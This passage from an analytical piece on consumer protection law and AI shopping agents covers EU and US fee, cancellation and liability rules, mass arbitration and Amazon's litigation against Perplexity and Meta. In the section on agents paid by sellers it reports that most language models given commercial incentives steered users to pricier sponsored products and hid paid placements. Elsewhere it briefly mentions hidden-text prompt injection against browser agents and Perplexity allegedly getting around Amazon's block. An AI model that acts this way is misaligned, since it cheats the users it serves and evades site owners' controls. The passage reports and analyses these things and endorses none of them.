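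*Consumer Agents*, a 2026 law review article by Van Loo, makes the opposite case. It argues that businesses have countless ways to make people pay more and that regulators can't ban them one at a time. If lawmakers relied only on direct regulation, they would either miss many of these practices or have to supervise much of the economy as closely as they supervise public utilities.

A building code suits features that every purchase shares, such as the total price or a way to cancel. It can't be used to work out whether a free replacement car is worth $4 to the traveller, but an agent might be able to, so both are useful. Willis's objection is strongest if lawmakers cite agents as a reason to remove protections that now apply to everyone.

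### Rules that fix the outcome

Some rules protect a buyer even if neither she nor her agent reads anything. In the EU, a business that sells an extra through a pre-ticked box has to refund the payment. If the traveller rented her car in Spain, she could reclaim what she paid for the damage cover. This rule would matter less if her agent always unticked the box, but an agent could also make it more useful by claiming refunds that people don't know about.

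The FTC's fee rule, which took effect on May 12, 2025, regulates how sellers show fees but doesn't limit the fees themselves. It covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotel rooms, but not car rentals. A seller that advertises a price must include all mandatory fees in it and show this total more prominently than other prices.

An agent that always calculated the full price would hardly need this rule. Current agents may still need it, since those tested by Li and colleagues often chose a product based on the misleading price in the search results. Because no price in a stream of data is more prominent than another, a version of the rule for agents would have to specify where the total goes.

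Cancellation rules would matter more if agents read terms, because an agent that finds a forgotten subscription saves the customer no money until it can cancel. In 2024, the FTC adopted a rule to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down before it took effect, but New York City adopted its own version in July 2026 (Bode, 2026, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*). A 2010 federal law requires online sellers to get a customer's express informed consent before charging for a subscription and to offer a simple way to stop the charges, but it doesn't settle whether an agent can be informed on the customer's behalf.

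The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders before subscription payments, an easy way to cancel, and cooling-off periods at the start and after some renewals. The government postponed the start of these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. An agent that tracks dates would make the reminders less important, and might archive them before its user saw them. The cooling-off periods would become more valuable, because the agent would keep users from missing them.

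Under the Digital Fairness Act, consumers would get a reminder at the end of a free trial, and a paid contract would no longer begin unless they expressly confirmed it, according to *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Busch welcomes this but points out that a seller could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the trial.

Einav and colleagues' work on replacement cards suggests that this rule could be effective, because many people stop paying for a subscription when continuing requires them to act. At least for free trials, the rule would give people without agents much of the benefit of having an agent that cancels subscriptions for them. But it could fail for people whose agents have standing permission to keep their services running, because an agent might confirm the paid contract automatically. The law would have to specify whether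 that counts as the consumer's confirmation.

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment, cited by Domínguez de Olazábal, that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. Businesses would have 12 months to prepare after the law entered into force, and *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable under which it would apply in full by 2030 at the latest.

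### Agents that earn money from sellers

An agent can protect its user from a seller only if it works for the user. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, by the campaigners Owens and Law (2026), describes a study by the University of Washington and Princeton in which most language models given a commercial incentive steered users towards more expensive sponsored products. Some did so even when an identical product cost half as much. The models also failed to disclose paid placements.

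Owens and Law add that Walmart customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't, according to the company's chief executive. That gives shops a reason to supply an assistant, although Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people planning a large purchase may be more likely to use one.

Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with such conflicts. It would apply to a shop's own assistant as well as to an independent agent, but not to financial services. On first use, the consumer would choose one of three settings:

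- The agent asks her to confirm every contract.
- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria she has set, such as a price limit.
- It never asks.

Whatever she chose, if the agent's supplier earned a commission from the rental company or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation before booking. William Fry notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by sellers would repeatedly have to stop and ask for confirmation.

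This gives suppliers a reason to avoid commissions, because interruptions make an agent less useful. But the protection is another notice to a human reader, and Meta's executives already worry that people who see too many requests will approve them by reflex. If commissions fund free agents but not paid ones, people who can't afford a subscription would get most of these notices and most of the biased recommendations.

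The European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, which preceded its model rules on conflicts of interest, sets out broader principles, including that consumer law and information duties should still apply when a digital assistant makes the contract. Another principle concerns disclosing that someone is using an assistant. If a buyer's agent had to identify itself, sellers could more easily reserve their good terms for people with agents.

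Van Loo would go beyond disclosure by having the law remove obstacles that keep consumer agents from working and then make sure the agents are loyal. In the 1930s, Congress strengthened the help that workers got from unions and investors got from regulated advisers, but it gave consumers no comparable helpers. People may trust an agent too much and can't easily check its work, so some agents might need a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first.

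Under a disclosure rule, the traveller's agent could recommend a $200 rental that pays the agent's supplier a commission over an equally good one for $160, as long as it told her about the commission and she agreed. Under a fiduciary duty, it would have to recommend the $160 rental. If the cheaper company had a harsher arbitration clause, the fiduciary duty would be harder to apply, because the agent would need to know how much she cared about the clause.

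Senator Mark Warner (2026) has proposed something similar in the United States. His draft bill would require agents with access to email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that suppliers would have to register their agents with the FTC and keep real-time records of what the agents do. Warner released the draft for comment on June 29 and had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) appeared two days later.

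Becher, who also co-wrote the smart readers article, and Bartholomew propose other safeguards in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. Suppliers would publish "algorithmic nutrition labels" showing which sources an agent consults, how it weighs its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Users could take their preferences and history to a rival agent, and switch off automation for purchases they wanted to make themselves, such as gifts. Any new law would expire after a set period unless lawmakers renewed it, because the technology changes quickly.

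Most people would probably ignore the labels, as they ignore other disclosures. But Bartholomew and Becher also want independent auditors to verify the labels, and journalists or consumer groups could use the results to compare agents. The right to move to a rival would then give suppliers a reason to care about a bad result. Bartholomew and Becher add age limits to their proposals in the abstract of their longer paper, in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*.

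### Who pays when an agent misses a clause

Even a loyal agent will make mistakes. The traveller's agent might leave the damage cover ticked although she told it to decline all extras, costing her $80. CERRE's paper finds that existing rules give little guidance on how consumers, agent suppliers and sellers should share such losses.

In the EU, she could reclaim the money from the rental company under the rule on ticked boxes. In the United States, she would probably have to persuade the company, her card issuer or the agent's supplier to reimburse her. Federal law makes card issuers investigate disputed charges, which Van Loo treats as an early example of the law enlisting companies to help consumers. But the rental company could reply that her agent had authority to book and accepted the cover.

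Her claim against the supplier may also fail. The supplier's standard terms are likely to limit its liability. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced rental. Under separate EU rules on digital services, a supplier has to fix a defective agent or reduce its price, but whether it also owes her the $80 depends on national law.

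There is a good case for making the agent's supplier pay when the page was clear and the agent missed the box. If this happens in one rental out of 100, it costs users an average of 80 cents per rental. A single user can do little to make the agent more accurate, but the supplier can correct the error for everyone. If the supplier had to cover the loss, it could charge users 80 cents more per rental or spend money on reducing the errors.

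Supplier liability would work badly when the seller caused the mistake. The rental company would keep the $80 while the supplier compensated the customer, so the company would have an incentive to keep confusing agents. If the company hid an instruction in the page, it should have to return the money itself. The records that Warner's draft requires could help a court tell a careless agent from a deceptive page.

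Suppliers would probably also respond by asking users to approve more. If the agent showed the traveller a summary that listed the damage cover and she tapped "approve", the supplier could say the mistake was hers. A court that accepted this without asking how clearly the summary presented the cover would bring back the duty to read, but for the agent's summary instead of the seller's terms.

If the agent overlooks a clause without a price, such as the arbitration clause, the traveller has lost something only if she would have acted differently had she known. If every company at the airport has the same clause, she would probably have rented the car anyway, so the agent's supplier would owe her nothing. If one rival offered the same car without the clause, her loss would depend on a dispute that might never arise. Liability could therefore push suppliers to catch $80 charges but give them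 little reason to read the rest of the contract carefully.

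## What sellers do when agents contest terms or try to enter

Sellers don't always enforce the clauses they write. The rental company's contract lets it charge $10 a gallon if a car comes back without a full tank, but the clerk may ignore a tank that is almost full, or drop the charge if the traveller complains. If agents complained on behalf of every customer, such clauses would earn sellers less. Sellers could respond by rewriting the clauses, making disputes harder, or keeping agents off their websites.

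### Harsh terms and lenient clerks

In *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* (2006), the law professor Lucian Bebchuk and the judge Richard Posner argued that a harsh term can be good for honest customers. Suppose the rental company promised not to charge for refuelling if the tank was "nearly full". Some customers would return the car three-quarters full and insist that was close enough. A strict clause lets the company charge those customers and still waive the fee for someone who filled up five miles from the airport.

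Bebchuk and Posner thought customers could often trust a company with this discretion because it has a reputation to protect. A customer usually has none, so a balanced contract would favour the customers most willing to abuse it. Their argument is weaker if the company doesn't depend on repeat business, or if mistreated customers have no good way to warn others.

Meirav Furth-Matzkin found this kind of leniency in a field study of Chicago shops. Testers tried to return clothes without a receipt, and clerks often accepted returns that the shop's written policy allowed them to refuse. The study supports the claim that sellers often treat customers better than their contracts require. But a clerk can't easily tell who is honest, and may give way to whoever argues most confidently.

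Arbel and another law professor, Roy Shapira, use the word "nudnik", from the Yiddish for a pest, for a customer who complains when most people would let the matter drop. Nudniks can protect everyone else if their complaints lead a seller to change its behaviour. But a seller that can identify them from its data can instead refund them and go on charging everybody else. That is harder if every customer has an agent that keeps complaining.

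### What happens when every agent asks

Suppose the company charges 100 out of every 1,000 renters $50 each for refuelling, and the fuel costs it $15 per refuelled car (the figures are invented). Ten of the 100 complain, and the company refunds them in full. It keeps $4,500 and spends $1,500 on fuel, so it makes $3,000. If agents complained for all 100 and the company still refunded everyone, it would lose $1,500.

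The company could then write a more lenient rule into the contract, such as charging $15 for fuel with no added fee. It would break even on refuelling, and renters without agents would benefit too. It could make up the lost $3,000 by raising the price of every rental by $3, if competition allowed.

Or the company could stop giving refunds. This would hurt honest renters who had filled up five miles away, including those without agents who used to get refunds by asking politely. Bebchuk and Posner's argument suggests that sellers will do this if they can no longer tell honest requests from opportunistic ones, and an agent can write an equally convincing complaint for either.

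Agents can also provide evidence that few people would bother to collect. A petrol receipt and a dated photograph of the gauge would help the company identify the renters who deserve a refund. It could publish a rule that anyone with this evidence pays nothing, so that renters would have a right to the waiver instead of depending on the clerk's discretion. Waivers that depend on facts an agent can prove therefore seem more likely to become rules, while those granted as favours seem more likely to disappear.

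The courtesy exception that Muse won for its user in Houston was worth $54.11. If each of Muse's ten million users got one exception of that size, the exceptions would cost shops about $540 million. A shop can afford them only while few customers ask. If many did, it might limit each customer to one a year, or have its own software refuse all but the most valuable customers.

The maker of a popular agent would also see the outcomes of thousands of requests. It could learn that a particular company always gives in after the second message, and its agents would then always send a second message. The company would have to change its policy or give everyone the refund.

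### Mass arbitration

Disputes between US companies and thousands of individual claimants show how the cost of handling claims can defeat the purpose of a clause. After *Concepcion*, many companies relied on arbitration clauses that banned class actions, expecting few people to arbitrate small claims one at a time. To make the clauses fair enough for courts to enforce, companies often agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees. Law firms then used advertising to sign up thousands of customers or workers and filed their individual claims all at once.

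In one of the best-known cases, about 6,250 couriers filed claims against the delivery company DoorDash, arguing that it should have treated them as employees. The American Arbitration Association charged the company $1,900 per claim, or nearly $12 million, before an arbitrator had heard any of the cases. DoorDash resisted, and in 2020 a federal judge in California ordered it to arbitrate with about 5,000 of the couriers, as its contract required.

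The same fee would change the rental company's calculation. Suppose it wrongly charges 10,000 renters $50 each and collects $500,000. If ten of them file claims and win, the company pays $19,500 in fees and refunds and keeps the rest. If 1,000 of them file, it pays $1.95 million. Overcharging stops being profitable once the share of wronged customers who file reaches

charge ÷ (charge + fee) = 50 ÷ 1,950, or about 2.6%.

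With the $10 margin used earlier, a $3 clause would pay for itself only once about 23% of customers read the contract and left. So if each claim is expensive for the seller to handle, it can take far fewer agents to discipline the seller by contesting terms than by shopping around.

The seller pays the fee even if the claim has no merit. A company that faces a $1,900 fee could save money by paying $500 to settle a baseless $50 claim. Companies complain that mass arbitration forces them to settle before anyone has examined the merits. Claimants' lawyers reply that the companies chose arbitration and banned class actions, which would have handled the claims together.

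Companies have rewritten their clauses in several ways:

- Some dropped arbitration. Amazon did so in 2021, after customers filed about 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers.
- Others require a customer to send an individual notice and take part personally in a call with the company before filing.
- Many make claims proceed in batches or let a few test cases go first, so that the company doesn't owe all the fees at once.
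- Some chose another arbitration provider with rules designed for large groups of similar claims.

The personal call would be a serious obstacle for agents, because an agent could prepare 1,000 complaints in minutes but each person would still have to answer the telephone. Handling claims in batches can also cause long delays. In 2022, a federal district court in California considered a clause in Verizon's terms that allowed ten claims at a time. The court calculated that, with 2,712 customers and about seven months per batch, the last cases would finish after roughly 156 years.

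Courts have sometimes ruled against companies. In 2022, a New York appeals court refused to block about $91 million in fees that the American Arbitration Association had billed Uber for some 31,000 claims. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration clause. The clause sent disputes to a new arbitration provider, whose rules allowed the outcome of a few cases to bind customers who had no chance to take part in them.

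But in *Wallrich v. Samsung*, also in 2024, the Seventh Circuit reversed an order that would have made Samsung arbitrate with about 35,000 people and pay the fees. The customers had not provided enough evidence that each had an arbitration agreement with the company. Agents could make that evidence much easier to gather, since they can already search their users' inboxes for receipts.

The American Arbitration Association has also changed its fees. Since January 2024, a company facing a mass filing has paid a flat $8,125 to start the process, with further fees if the cases proceed. For 1,000 claims, the first stage now costs about $8 per claim instead of $1,900. This removes much of the pressure on companies to settle bad claims immediately, but also to take good ones seriously. If agents start filing claims in large numbers, arbitration providers' fee schedules could matter as much as any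 contract term.

### Card disputes and AI-written complaints

The traveller can also dispute the $50 charge with her card issuer. Van Loo points out that US federal law lets the issuer withhold payment from the seller while it investigates. If she wins, the issuer reverses the payment (a chargeback). She normally has to dispute a billing error within 60 days of the statement, and an agent would not forget the deadline.

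Many small disputes cost a seller more to contest than it can expect to recover. If a response takes $25 of staff time and the seller wins 40% of such disputes, contesting a $50 charge recovers $20 on average, so the seller does better to let the customer keep the money even if the charge was correct. The seller usually also owes its payment processor a fee for each dispute.

Card networks such as Visa also monitor how often customers dispute a seller's charges. A seller whose rate stays high, often around 1% of payments, may have to pay penalties and could eventually lose the ability to take cards. So a small number of agents could put a company at risk, even an honest one if they disputed every charge their users had forgotten. Sellers could respond by closing the accounts of customers who file disputes, or by automating their replies, which would reduce the $25 cost.

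People already use AI to write complaints. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that about 18% of the text in consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was AI-assisted by late 2024. They inferred this from changes in word use across hundreds of thousands of complaints, so the estimate can't identify which individual complaints were AI-assisted. It measures help with writing, not agents filing complaints by themselves.

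Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that financial companies were more likely to offer relief when a complaint appeared to be AI-written. Their experiments suggested that AI editing itself made complaints more persuasive, though people who use AI may also have stronger cases or be more persistent. Some of that advantage could disappear once everyone's complaints are well written, because a careful letter will no longer suggest that the customer is serious if an agent can produce one in a second.

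### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

A seller can refuse to deal with agents instead of answering their complaints or losing revenue from the charges they avoid. The leading US case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use an identifying label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. Its complaint, quoted by PPC Land, alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it.

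In a letter to Perplexity dated October 31, Amazon (2025) argued that hidden agents put customers' private data at risk and violated its Conditions of Use. Amazon sued in November, calling Comet's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity had already publicly accused Amazon of bullying.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though its customers had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). The order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site and required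 Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit later suspended the order during the appeal.

### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

On August 4, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges took this to mean a person. They held that Comet's assistant is a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

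The way Comet works was crucial. Rijo (2026) describes the steps in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as where to click, for the user's browser to carry out. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

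The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the evidence for its concern that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

The ruling is narrow. The court judged who would probably win under two anti-hacking laws, based on an incomplete record. It left open whether the result would change if an agent acted more independently or a company's servers contacted Amazon directly. It did not decide contract or tort claims. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users", as Goldman notes in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

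On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026)). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon alleges that what Perplexity told the judges did not match its own servers. The August decision depended on a description of how those servers work, so a different description could change the result.

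### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Meta's agent, Muse. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the product, and Meta had declined. On September 20, Amazon began telling Muse users in a popup that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

Few of those customers are likely to have read these conditions, but the duty to read makes the conditions binding anyway. The duty therefore helps Amazon exclude software that could read them. A Muse agent that checked the contract before shopping would find that the conditions exclude it.

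Amazon might have a stronger anti-hacking case against Meta than against Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer, but Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A court could decide that Meta's own computers are contacting Amazon's. Meta could answer that its machine only follows the user's instructions, as a browser does. Cooley advises AI developers that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk.

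This gives agent makers an incentive to run their products on users' own devices. But an agent in the cloud can keep working while the user's phone is off, so it can catch a price drop or a cancellation deadline overnight. The legal test could therefore discourage a useful design for reasons that have little to do with how well the agent protects its user.

### What sellers can still use to block agents

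A seller can still sue for breach of its terms of service or for trespass to chattels, which means interference with its property, here its servers. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists unfair competition as another possible claim. In an earlier dispute over scraping, the data company hiQ won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the CFAA, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

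A contract claim is harder to bring against an agent's maker that never accepted the seller's terms, and the seller's clearest contract is with its customer. If the customer counts as the one who "accesses" the site, she may also be breaking its rules. Commenting on the ruling, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, and warns that people could face serious liability if they don't check that they have permission to visit each site.

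Retailers probably won't sue many individual shoppers, because closing an account is cheaper. Losing the account could be a severe penalty for using an agent to compare prices if the customer has years of purchases or a prepaid subscription. A court could still examine whether the customer had proper notice of the ban and whether its consequences were unconscionable.

The ruling on access also fits the view that an agent's click counts as its user's. It concerns anti-hacking law, not contract law, but a seller could use similar reasoning to hold the traveller to an arbitration clause. The seller would look inconsistent, though, if it enforced an agent's purchase while insisting that the agent had no right of access.

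Technical barriers are often quicker than lawsuits. Sellers can require visitors to log in, look for signs of automated browsing, limit how many pages a visitor can request, or require software to identify itself. They can also move an important step offline. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, requiring people to cancel by telephone stopped most online agents.

Blocking agents can be profitable even if it drives customers away. Suppose the rental company earns $10 on the traveller's booking and another $50 if she buys the damage cover, which her agent always declines. If the company lets agents in, it earns $10 per agent user. If it blocks them, it earns $60 from each person who comes back, books by hand and overlooks the ticked box. Blocking is more profitable if more than one in six agent users do this. If only half of the returning customers buy the cover, more than about 29% of agent users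 have to return for blocking to be more profitable.

If a small rental company at a busy airport blocks customers' agents, it may not get many of those customers back, because their agents can book elsewhere. Amazon can expect more people to return. So the sellers best able to exclude agents may be the ones with the least competition, whose customers could most use the help.

### Sellers' reasons for keeping control

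Amazon told reporters that it blocked Muse partly because the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. Both statements about the login details could be true, since Meta's systems can store a password without showing it to the language model.

The security concern is at least partly justified. The December 2025 audit of eight browser agents found vulnerabilities in all of them, and hidden text on a page can give an agent false instructions. If a hijacked agent spends a customer's money, the customer will probably complain to the shop first. Sellers also look for unusual browsing to catch people using stolen cards, which becomes harder if honest customers' purchases are automated too.

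Agents can also put more load on a website. A person might look at the first page of results and buy something, but an agent that checked everything in the large catalogue used by Li and colleagues would have to open 88 pages. It might then return every day to check for a lower price. The seller would pay to serve all those pages even if the agent bought nothing.

These problems call for identification, secure logins and limits on traffic, but not a complete ban. Amazon goes further and argues that a business should decide whether to take part at all. It compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which need the cooperation of restaurants and airlines. But those services usually sell through their own storefronts. An agent that logs in to a customer's account and buys for her at the listed price is more like a friend she has asked to shop for her.

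Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. It made $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its total revenue, and an agent may ignore a sponsored listing that a person would click. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages may reflect its customers' interests or its own, because personalisation may help customers find what they want but also helps Amazon decide what they see. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, the wider fight is over who will control the relationship with the customer.

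### Van Loo's case for access mandates

Companies were obstructing helpful tools long before shopping agents used language models. One of Van Loo's examples is Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter ended the app's free access to its service, and the business failed. Facebook successfully sued Power Ventures, a company that brought people's social media accounts together, under the CFAA. Van Loo says bargain-hunting assistants and tools that worked with bank accounts met similar obstacles.

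He thinks Congress probably overlooked consumers' helpers in the 1930s because there were so few of them. Real estate and travel agents worked for the seller, consumer cooperatives never accounted for more than 1.5% of retail sales, and *Consumer Reports* had only about 55,000 subscribers during the Second World War. For most purchases, paying someone to visit several shops would have cost more than it saved.

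Software has made such help cheap. Van Loo cites an estimate that removing the cost of searching for car insurance alone would be worth $1,138 a year to each insured driver. But an agent can't deliver that saving if insurers won't let it see their prices.

Van Loo therefore wants the law to make some companies admit consumers' agents. US law already gives similar access to other kinds of helper. Stockbrokers can trade on exchanges, and unions can get employees' contact details. California's 2018 privacy law gives consumers the right to get their own data in a machine-readable form and pass it to a third party. Some newer laws require dominant companies to share data with outside tools. Van Loo also proposes duties of loyalty, because an agent that sellers have to admit could still act against its user's interests.

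Van Loo considers this approach fairly conservative because it relies more on private helpers than on regulators. A government that requires access still has to decide which companies must provide it, which agents qualify and how much traffic is reasonable. Van Loo acknowledges that evidence that such laws work is limited so far. Large agent makers could also become gatekeepers. Meta is big enough not to need protection from Amazon, and a mandate that helped Meta's Muse could leave shoppers dependent on Meta instead.

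A narrow mandate could avoid some of these problems. It might require large sellers to let a customer's authorised agent do whatever she can do in her own account, such as view the full price, read the terms, buy, cancel and dispute a charge. The agent would have to identify itself, log in securely and respect reasonable traffic limits. The EU's withdrawal button already comes close to this for one step, withdrawing from a contract.

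However, a company that can identify agents can also give their users different prices and terms. A right of access would not prevent this unless it also required the company to offer agents the same prices and terms as people.
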